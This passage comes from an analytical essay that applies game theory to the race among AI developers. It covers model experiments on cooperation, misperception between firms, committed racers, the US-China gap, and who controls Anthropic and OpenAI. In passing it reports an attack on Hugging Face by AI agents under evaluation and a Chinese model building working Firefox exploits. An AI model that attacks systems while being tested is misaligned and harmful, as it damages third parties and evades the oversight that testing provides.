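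The team also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's unsafe rate rose steadily with the number of companies. But adding companies also changed the payoffs, so the results can't isolate the effect of having more rivals. If everyone plays safe, each company earns about 0.3 points a round in a race of three, but loses 0.2 points a round in a race of five.

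### When a story changes the choice

*GT-HARMBENCH* compares the two games more directly. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 language models 490 stories with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and 317 with those of a stag hunt. In one story, a fictional company called NovaMind has to choose between finishing its safety work on a system that will run power grids and rushing the system out before a rival does. The narrator says that rushing while the rival delays would be "clearly the best case", which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. People disagree about whether real AI firms would also gain most by rushing while a rival delays.

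Each model chose for both sides without knowing the other side's choice. On average, both sides cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent of the stag hunts. The gap is surprisingly small, given that cooperating goes against a player's interest in the first game and can be the best move in the second. Five of the models cooperated less often in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma.

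The researchers then removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs. These are the results for five models:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Prisoner's dilemma, numbers only | Stag hunt, story | Stag hunt, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 31% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 26% | 32% |
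| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 84% | 22% |

When Claude 4.5 Opus was given only numbers, it refused to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperated in the stag hunt, which is close to standard textbook advice. When the prisoner's dilemma was presented as a story, it nearly always cooperated. This may be because the stories mention harm to patients, workers or the public, which the payoffs leave out. In their written reasoning, four models expressed concern for everyone's welfare more often when the joint outcome was good, and concern for their own payoff more often when it was bad.

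A player that cares about such harm may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the experimenter's payoffs describe one. The same could be true of a chief executive whose company would profit from racing but who also cares about the people a disaster would hurt.

These choices are weaker evidence about how AI systems would act for themselves, because the models in the benchmark were recommending moves to somebody else. When the two sides used different models, cooperation fell by an average of 13 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 7 in the stag hunt.

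Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results by adding a sentence or two to each story. When the added text said that a trusted mediator had recommended a particular move, the best joint outcome became 31 percentage points more common across all the games and six models. The recommended move was the one that led to a good joint outcome, so this may show only that models take advice.

In chicken, some of the additions did harm. Adding a statement that the other side had promised to give way raised the share of cases in which neither side gave way from 6 to 26 per cent, and adding that it had signed a binding contract to do so raised the share to 38 per cent. If AI firms were playing chicken, one firm's pledge of restraint might therefore encourage the others to race.

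## How firms could mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma

The players in those experiments were told their payoffs, but the leaders of an AI firm have to estimate their own and guess their rivals'. They may therefore believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are in an assurance game.

A firm could mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma in two ways. It may misjudge its own payoffs, for example by overrating the safety of its own system and so putting its payoff from racing while its rival restrains (T) at 60 when the true figure is 45. Or it may know its own payoffs but wrongly believe that its rival would rather race alone than restrain jointly. A firm that makes the first error would race even against a rival it trusted completely, so only better evidence about the danger could change its mind. A firm that makes the second error needs better evidence about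 its rival.

### The option nobody listed

A firm can misjudge its own payoffs by leaving one of them out. A footnote in the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. It concluded that Britain should build.

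The memo compared P with S, which shows what to do if the rival goes ahead. It could not show whether Britain would have preferred mutual restraint to building alone, which requires comparing R with T. Tan's argument that the size of a disaster cancels out has the same gap. A company's board could also make this mistake by discussing only what would happen if the company slowed down and its rivals didn't.

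### Plous and the perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous thought the second error might explain the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers had usually modelled it as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) checked that model against survey data from the United States Senate and from people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and against the two countries' official declarations.

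The results suggested what Plous called a "perceptual dilemma". Each side most wanted both to disarm, but believed that the other most wanted to be the only one armed. In the terms used for AI firms, each had R > T and thought the other had T > R. Each would therefore arm, because it expected the other to arm regardless. Plous returned to the question in *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993).

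The evidence is weaker on the Soviet side, because people standing in for Soviet leaders may not share their preferences. Official declarations don't help much either, because a government that hoped to exploit its rival's disarmament would also say it wanted both sides to disarm.

In an experiment reported in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) put people in either a perceptual dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma and varied the strategy they faced. A "status quo" strategy kept them competing in both. A strategy of disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. If this holds for AI firms, a unilateral step towards restraint is more likely to succeed when the firms have misread each other than when they are in a real prisoner's dilemma.

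### How caution comes to look like aggression

Jervis explains how such a misreading can start. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Leaders who don't understand this fail to see that their own weapons may alarm others and that others may be arming out of fear. A state that assumes everyone knows it is peaceful will conclude that only an aggressor could object to its weapons.

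Jervis illustrates this with a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, Soviet fear of the alliance would have been proof of Soviet guilt.

AI firms could make the same mistake. A firm that sees itself as the responsible one may view its own fast progress as a way to keep AI in safe hands. When a rival speeds up in response, the firm may take this as proof that the rival cares only about winning.

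### Two willing firms that never find out

Suppose two firms have the payoffs used earlier for an assurance game (T = 45, R = 50, P = 25 and S = 5), so both prefer joint restraint. Each needs to be 80 per cent sure that the other will restrain. But each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is a committed racer, a developer that will race whatever anyone else does or offers. Even if each were certain that a willing rival would restrain, it would be only 70 per cent sure of restraint. Both therefore race, and each gets 25 instead of 50.

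A year later, each firm sees that the other has raced. A committed racer and a willing firm with the same fears would both have done that, so the evidence doesn't favour either explanation. Each firm's estimate stays at 30 per cent, and would remain there after ten years of racing.

The estimate can even get worse if the firms make the mistake Jervis describes. Suppose firm A thinks its good intentions are so obvious that a willing rival would have only an even chance of racing in any year. Each year that firm B races then raises A's estimate of the probability that B is a committed racer, from 30 per cent to 46 per cent after one year, 63 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three, even though B wants the same thing as A.

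Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) analyse a general version of this game in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. If either player's estimate of the probability that its opponent is "bad" exceeds a cutoff, the only equilibrium is conflict. With the payoffs above, the cutoff is 20 per cent. Suppose everyone knew that A wanted joint restraint, but A thought there was a 30 per cent chance that B was bad. A would race, and B would race because it expected A to.

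The firms have a better chance of mutual restraint if one moves first and the other can see its move. A willing B would follow A's restraint, and any B would race if A raced. A can then expect a payoff of 36.5 from restraining itself first and 25 from racing. Under these formulas, A should restrain itself first unless it puts the chance that B is a committed racer above 56 per cent.

That advantage disappears if B is too likely to mistake A's restraint for racing. With A's fear at 30 per cent, going first stops being worthwhile once the chance of this mistake exceeds about 37 per cent. AI firms could easily misread each other in this way, because a rival may attribute a delayed training run to a technical problem or suspect that work is continuing in secret.

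Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a repeated game in which the players take turns going first. If both always know what the other saw, two well-meaning players eventually learn to trust each other. But if neither can tell whether the other misread its move, a single mistake can start a conflict in which they stop learning for good. The players in this model care only about the present round, so they are less willing than real firms to try to build trust.

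Scholars dispute how often such mistakes cause conflicts. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that only a small proportion of observed conflicts are likely to be tragic spirals between states that merely want security. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not be true when the players meet repeatedly, even if they hardly ever misread each other. If Kydd is right, an AI race that continues after years of contact between the firms probably reflects a real conflict of interest.

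### Kydd's costly reassurance

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy players can end mistrust by reassuring each other, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Both kinds lose if they hold back and the other side exploits them, but an untrustworthy player also gives up the chance to exploit the other side. Some steps are therefore worth the risk only to a player that wants to cooperate. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose unilateral withdrawals from Europe persuaded even suspicious observers that the Soviet Union no longer wanted to expand.

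In Kydd's model, the players choose twice, and the stakes can differ between rounds. If the first round's stakes are too low, an untrustworthy player will fake restraint to exploit its rival later, but if they are too high, even a trustworthy player won't risk restraint.

We can apply this to the two willing firms. Suppose each fears that the other would rather race alone (worth 50) than restrain jointly (worth 45), and is cunning enough to hold back once as a trick. The table shows how much has to be at stake in the first round, as a multiple of the stakes in the second, for restraint to be fully convincing:

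| Initial belief that the rival is willing | Least that a racer would not fake | Most that a willing firm would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 7.0 |

As Kydd claims, at every level of trust a firm can take some step that reassures its rival. But the step must be larger when the firms already trust each other a good deal, because a firm that wants to race has more to gain by fooling a rival that is nearly convinced.

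Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They gave each player either assurance-game or prisoner's dilemma payoffs and told them only the odds that their partner had each kind. As the model predicts, pairs in which both players had assurance-game payoffs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Players with assurance-game payoffs sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest.

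However, reassurance worked much less well than it should have. When players began with only a one-in-three chance of facing a willing partner, 60 to 80 per cent of willing pairs ended in conflict, even at intermediate stakes. The players knew each other's possible payoffs exactly, which AI firms never do, so firms may find reassurance even harder.

### Evaluators and the training delay

A firm committed to racing would lose little by admitting embedded evaluators unless they could find out that it was racing and tell its rivals. If they could, admitting them would hurt a racing firm far more than one that was holding back, which is what Kydd's test requires. Evaluators who check only whether a finished model is safe would not provide this reassurance. A promise of access, like Altman's, does not provide it either until evaluators are at work with the power to report on a firm's pace.

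Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence, because a firm bent on winning would not want to give up the time. But in Kydd's model, a committed racer might also accept a small loss in the first round if it thought its rivals would relax before a much larger second round. Six weeks could be such a loss if the firms expect the next few years to decide who controls superintelligence.

An inconclusive step can still be useful, though. To raise a rival's confidence from 70 to 80 per cent, a step only has to be about 1.7 times as likely to come from a willing firm as from a committed racer. For example, it would be enough if a willing firm had a 60 per cent chance of delaying its training and a committed racer 35 per cent. The delay could plausibly meet that standard.

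Even so, rivals would be reassured by Anthropic's delay, but Anthropic would learn nothing about them. If the firms then had to choose at the same time, Anthropic would still be only 70 per cent sure of its rival and would race, and the rival would foresee this. To avoid a race, either the rival has to take a convincing step of its own, or Anthropic has to be willing to hold back first and let the rival respond.

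### What the firms seem to believe about each other

To find out whether AI firms are in a perceptual dilemma, we would need to know how each firm ranks the four outcomes and how it thinks its rivals rank them. Their leaders' public calls for a joint slowdown are better evidence of a firm's own ranking than of what it believes about its rivals' rankings.

The employees who signed the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), thought competitive pressure kept each firm from slowing down alone, but that doesn't show that they thought their rivals preferred to race. A firm may correctly predict that a rival will race and still be wrong about the rival's reasons.

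The petition may have reduced the misunderstanding. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The signatories also included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, so each firm could see senior people at its rival asking for the same thing. But they asked only for the means to slow down, and they gave up little by signing.

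The firms also show signs of mistrusting each other. Berkowitz described the September endorsements as an interruption to years of feuds among firms that rarely agree on anything. Tan's account of leaders who each consider their own firm the safest suggests that they doubt their rivals' judgement, though not necessarily their rivals' wish to slow down. Jervis warns that voicing such suspicions can make them come true, because a player who hears that it isn't trusted has more reason to expect the other to defect.

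Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people trust the AI companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them. That distrust may hold up regulation, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic believes about OpenAI. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees competing incentives as an obstacle to a slowdown. If those incentives are strong enough to make T greater than R, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and the firms have not misunderstood each other.

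A survey like Plous's could help settle this by anonymously asking staff at each firm whether they would want their firm to race if every rival had verifiably stopped, and how they think their rivals' staff would answer. If most people at every firm said they would want their firm to stop but expected the others to race, that would be good evidence of a perceptual dilemma. Senior executives' answers would matter most, since they decide how fast their firms move.

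### Trusting the wrong firm

A firm can also make the opposite mistake and trust a rival that means to race. Jervis thought people who understand the security dilemma are especially prone to this, because they tend to see an aggressor as merely frightened. British leaders assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed caused the First World War. Their policy "helped destroy Europe", though it might have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

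With the payoffs above, a single firm loses more by trusting a rival that races (20) than by racing against a rival that holds back (5). But when two firms willing to hold back both race out of mistrust, each loses 25 compared with joint restraint, which is more than either would lose by misplaced trust.

The public may weigh the errors differently than firms do. In Gan's model, one firm's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe even if its rivals keep racing, so a firm that wrongly trusts its rivals to hold back can lose while everyone else gains. That would not hold if the trusting firm were the most careful one and its restraint gave the lead to a reckless rival.

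Firms can limit their losses from misplaced trust by testing it in small steps. Jervis recommends splitting one large exchange into smaller ones, so that a player who is cheated loses little and finds out early. If a firm held back for only the first tenth of the race before discovering that its rival was a committed racer, it would lose about 2 instead of 20, provided it could catch up. But if AI systems that improve their successors turn a short lead into a permanent one, the firm could not catch up, and it might lose the race after even a brief test.

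## What one developer who will race regardless does to the game

If there are only two firms and one will race regardless, joint restraint is impossible. With five firms, the other four can still restrain themselves, but whether they gain by it depends mostly on how far ahead or behind the racer is.

### Four rivals at 90 per cent

Suppose a firm has a critical belief of 0.8, and restraint works only if all four of its rivals join in. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to join and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is below 80 per cent, so the firm should race, even though it would show restraint if it faced only one of these rivals.

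Real firms don't decide independently, because they watch each other and face many of the same laws, investors and news. If firms would refuse only because of an event that stops all four, such as a government veto, the chance that all join is 90 per cent. If no two would refuse at the same time, the chance is 60 per cent. It reaches 80 per cent only if about two thirds of each firm's risk of refusing comes from causes that would stop all four.

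Restraint is more likely to succeed if it needs only three of the firm's four rivals to join. If each of the four is 90 per cent likely to join and they decide independently, the chance that at least three do is 95 per cent, so the firm should hold back. But if one is certain to race, the other three must all join. The chance of that is only 73 per cent, so the firm should still race unless it thinks each of them is at least about 93 per cent likely to join.

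### Ahead, level or behind

If the danger comes from the most capable system in existence, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a committed racer in the lead determines how great the danger is by itself. The firms behind it can't reduce that danger by slowing down, though they may not lose much by doing so if they had little chance of winning.

If a developer that will race regardless is level with the others, it takes the lead as soon as they slow down. The others give up their position without delaying the most dangerous system at all. The main remaining benefit of slowing down is that fewer firms are running risky systems.

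If the racer is behind, the leaders can slow down until it catches up. Suppose it is six months behind and progresses as fast as the leaders do when they race. If the leaders stop completely, it catches up in six months. If they continue at half speed, it catches up in twelve months, during which they make six months' worth of progress at racing speed. Either way, the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been, so the leaders can gain at most as much time as their lead.

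Amodei applied this reasoning to China in September. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei feared that those projects would take alignment risks that American companies avoid, or would succeed and let China dominate democracies militarily.

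Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it is ahead in. A country can lead a ranking of models while trailing in factories, drones or cyber defence, and a small advantage on the ranking may disappear with the next release. If so, letting a rival catch up for a few months would be much less dangerous than Amodei suggests, and the leaders could safely use up more of their lead.

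### What a racer behind does to the leaders' game

Using up a lead still has a cost, because the racer then has a chance of winning. Suppose two willing firms are level in the lead and a committed racer is behind them. The winner's prize is 100. If both leaders race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one does, it is sure to win. If both slow down until the racer catches up, all three have an equal chance. The risk of disaster is 40 per cent if either leader races, and each month of delay lowers it by 2 percentage points. The game between the two leaders then depends on how much else a firm would lose in a disaster, measured in multiples of the prize:

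| Delay available to the leaders | Deadlock if the further loss is | Prisoner's dilemma if it is | Assurance game if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 3 | Above 3 |
| 12 months | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.3 | Above 1.3 |
| 18 months | Never | Below 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| 20 months, with no committed racer | Never | Below 0.25 | Above 0.25 |

A committed racer can therefore turn an assurance game between the leaders into a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, but its effect is smaller the further behind the racer is. If a firm's further loss is three times the prize, a six-month delay is slightly too short for an assurance game. With a twelve-month delay, the critical belief is 0.43.

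### Racing to catch up proves little

We can't identify a committed racer just by seeing a firm race from behind. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower always races at full speed until it catches up, and then both firms pace themselves. The leader slows down to wait for it, provided that safety research isn't too far behind. The follower has reason to hurry because the leader would be less willing to wait for a slow one. A follower that is willing to pace itself therefore behaves like a committed racer until it catches up.

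The model has only two firms, but the point applies to every developer that is trying to catch up at the end of 2026. Their statements might be more informative. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, adds the head of Microsoft to the leaders who endorsed Amodei's call and reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Nvidia sells chips to developers, so Huang's opposition matters mainly because he has an interest in supplying whoever races. Meta is in neither group, but its silence is weak evidence that it is committed to racing, and some of its employees signed the July petition.

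Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But his essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Even a government that wanted joint restraint might well reject that package. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it is a sign that China will discuss the danger.

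In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu says he expects AI to match him within a year at writing the low-level programs that run AI models on chips. If he slacked off, he writes, other companies' models would still advance and end his career, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". His reasoning fits someone who races only because others do. However, Liu is one employee and doesn't set DeepSeek's pace. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply and openly, so he might oppose an agreement that kept them ahead.

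Chinese developers may see American firms as committed to racing. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May, argues that democracies must lead in AI. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but that promise doesn't depend on what Chinese developers do. A Chinese firm willing to restrain itself could conclude that Anthropic would never let it catch up.

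New entrants raise the chance that at least one developer will race regardless. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier firms with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares. If 24 developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being committed to racing, the chance that at least one was would be 71 per cent. But Chinese developers all answer to the same government, which could restrain all of them with one decision or push all of them to race.

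### How far behind the candidates are

The leading American firms are close together. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put models from OpenAI and Anthropic in joint first place on Epoch's capabilities index. Google's best model was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in that month's *Epoch Brief*). That was 8 points above Google's best score in October, but Google has released newer models since. If any of these three firms were a committed racer, the others would have little or no lead to use up.

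Chinese developers are further back, but the estimates vary with what is being measured:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity skill of the best open-weight model, from any country | 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models (Mantell and Stewart) |
| AI computing power that has reached each country since 2022 | 72% of the world's total in the United States, about 10% in China (Bogaart and colleagues) |

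Other estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models vary widely. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance difference at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Both figures can be right, because two models can get similar scores on a test even if one reached that level many months earlier.

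The gap in computing power is much larger. The United States has received about seven times as much as China since 2022, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about one to two years. Chinese developers are closer than that. Anthropic, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, attributes this to smuggled chips, access to American computing power through foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

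### "One racer exists, so restraint is pointless"

The title of Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sums up a common objection to pacing, that if China will race anyway, American restraint only helps it. The objection is sound if the racer is level or ahead and only the most capable system is dangerous, but either condition can fail.

When every developer's systems are dangerous, having fewer racers reduces the danger. Suppose each of five racing firms has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If all five race, the chance of at least one disaster is 41 per cent. If four of them restrain themselves enough to remove their own risk, it falls to 10 per cent, even though the committed racer still races.

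The attack on Hugging Face supports this view of the danger, because it came from agents under evaluation and did not depend on OpenAI winning any race. A developer that is behind can be dangerous too. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

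But restraint can increase the danger if the danger comes mainly from the winner's system and the racer is the most careless firm. Suppose a win by any of four careful firms would carry a 10 per cent risk, and a win by the committed racer would carry a 30 per cent risk. Letting the racer win would then triple the risk. Amodei's warning about Chinese projects relies on this kind of comparison, which gives the leaders a reason to stay ahead of the racer. They can do that without going as fast as possible.

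Parrack is more optimistic about how much the leaders could slow. He estimates that a leading American firm has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On that estimate, a leading firm that had used up its lead could stay level with the Chinese firm while going at just over half its maximum speed. The United States could still deploy about nine times as much AI as China.

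This depends on Chinese developers staying separate. If four of them, each the size of the one in Parrack's comparison, pooled their computing power, they would have more than the leading American firm. Parrack considers that China might be able to pool its computing power while the United States couldn't. He also warns that a lead is illusory if a rival can steal the model weights, and argues that pacing would give American firms time to improve their security.

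### Slowing the racer down

The leaders may also be able to slow the racer. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant question for pacing is how the gap would change if American firms slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, people and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes gains from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models.

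Suppose half of a racer's progress comes from copying the leaders' latest work. If the leaders stop, there is nothing new to copy, and the racer continues at half speed. It then takes twelve months to close a six-month gap, so the leaders gain twice as much time. In the table of the leaders' game, this lowers the further loss needed for an assurance game from more than 3 times the prize to more than 1.3 times. Nobody has measured the real proportion well.

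*America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that coordination among American firms alone might slow open models elsewhere while preserving the American lead, though it calls this speculation. It also considers that firms might release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress as much. That would give followers less to copy but do little about dangerous systems inside the leading firms.

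Export controls could slow the homegrown part. An analysis cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that strict sanctions on chips, equipment and components could delay China's self-sufficiency in chips from the early 2030s to the late 2030s. Stolen model weights would undo part of this advantage.

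These measures make most sense against a developer that really will race regardless, but they may confirm the fears of one that races because it is afraid. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) handles this uncertainty by ordering the steps. He would first pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and he would then go as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

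Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, a coalition without China could reduce the danger but not remove most of it. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a lead of six to nine months would provide a useful part of that time, and preventing the racer from copying others' work might provide the rest.

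## Investors, employees and founders as the players behind the firm

A firm's payoff is shorthand for the payoffs of the people who decide how fast it goes, and they don't all have the same things to gain or lose. A shareholder can lose only the value of the shares. An employee may own shares too, but also has a career and a life at risk. A founder may care less about the money than about controlling the technology or being remembered for it.

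### One race, four sets of payoffs

Suppose two equal firms compete for a prize. A firm that races alone wins 90 per cent of the time, and if either firm races, there is a 25 per cent chance of disaster. For each person below, winning is worth 100 in money.

- The shareholder owns part of one firm and would lose only that in a disaster.
- The investor also owns part of the rival, with half as much at stake there.
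- The employee would lose a further 200 in a disaster, for their own life and their family's.
- The founder fears a disaster as much as the employee does, but counts the glory of winning as worth 300 on top of the money.

| Person | T | R | P | S | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in one firm | 67.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 7.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| Investor in both firms | 71.3 | 75 | 56.3 | 41.3 | Assurance game | 0.80 |
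| Employee | 17.5 | 50 | −12.5 | −42.5 | Assurance game | 0.48 |
| Founder | 220 | 200 | 100 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |

The danger and the odds of winning are the same in every row. The employee would want the firm to hold back if its rival had about an even chance of doing the same. The shareholder would want the firm to race whatever the rival did, and so would the founder, despite fearing death as much as the employee does. If the founder valued the glory at less than about 186, the founder would be in an assurance game, like the employee.

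When Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left his job as a safety lead at OpenAI, he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to raise a family or retire. He said the industry was "stuck in a really bad equilibrium" because others could cut corners to catch up with a responsible developer (Fortune, 2025). His description could fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

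The shareholder's row leaves out harm to everyone else because shareholders' losses are capped, and insurance may not cover that harm. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about risks to the public.

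But many shareholders own more than one company. Suppose a pension fund's other holdings are worth 20 times what it would gain if the AI firm won. If a disaster cut the value of those holdings by more than 3.5 per cent, the fund would be in an assurance game. Even investors who care only about money may therefore want joint restraint, if their investments are spread widely enough.

### Owning both sides

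An investor with equal stakes in both firms doesn't care which one wins. For this investor, racing adds danger but no benefit, so they never lose by having one firm hold back, even if the other races. In the example, the game becomes an assurance game once an investor's stake in the rival reaches about 41 per cent of their stake in the firm.

Google competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report that about half of Google's and Amazon's recent profit gains from AI came from increases in the value of their Anthropic holdings. Google owns all of its own AI business, so in the example it would need about 41 per cent of Anthropic to be in an assurance game. With a 10 per cent stake, the risk at which the game switches would fall only from 44 to 40 per cent.

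Google's stake in Anthropic can weaken Google's motive to race but not Anthropic's, because Anthropic has no matching stake in Google. Google also cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, because its shares carry no votes. Common owners also have a less admirable reason to want their firms to compete less, since weaker competition keeps prices up.

### Who decides at Anthropic

The public bought shares in Anthropic in November 2026 but got almost no control over the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If most of them can't agree how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the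 purpose is to insulate the founders from outside pressure.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller. Each of the seven owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together their shares come to roughly 10 per cent of the company on Lichtenberg's figures. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The pledge weakens the purely financial motive to race, but a founder who wants to give money to good causes may still value every dollar of that equity, and the pledge does not reduce the wish to win.

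Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not its founders, has the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. The trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic has said that the trust can give leaders reason to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting "being the first to market above all other objectives". Trustees would gain no money if Anthropic won the race, so in the table's terms only the danger would count for them, though a trustee who thought Anthropic safer than its rivals might still want it to win.

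The trust's influence has limits, though. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026. But one resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left the trust's appointees with three of six votes, and the chief executive could break ties.

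Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust's members, who include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, make it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty legally allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't specify how much profit to give up.

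Control of Anthropic therefore rests mainly with its founders, so the founder's row matters more than the shareholder's. In October Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. Five weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next training run. The founders were evidently free to slow down for a while without waiting for their rivals.

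### OpenAI's board in 2023 and since

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that a board with legal control of a firm may be unable to make its decisions stick. The non-profit board, which had no financial stake in the company, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

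The crisis shows that directors can't easily enforce a decision if the staff can all leave for another firm. If a board ordered restraint against its employees' wishes, they might continue the race at a rival. The crisis doesn't show that employees would revolt against a pause, because the board had not said that it wanted to slow down.

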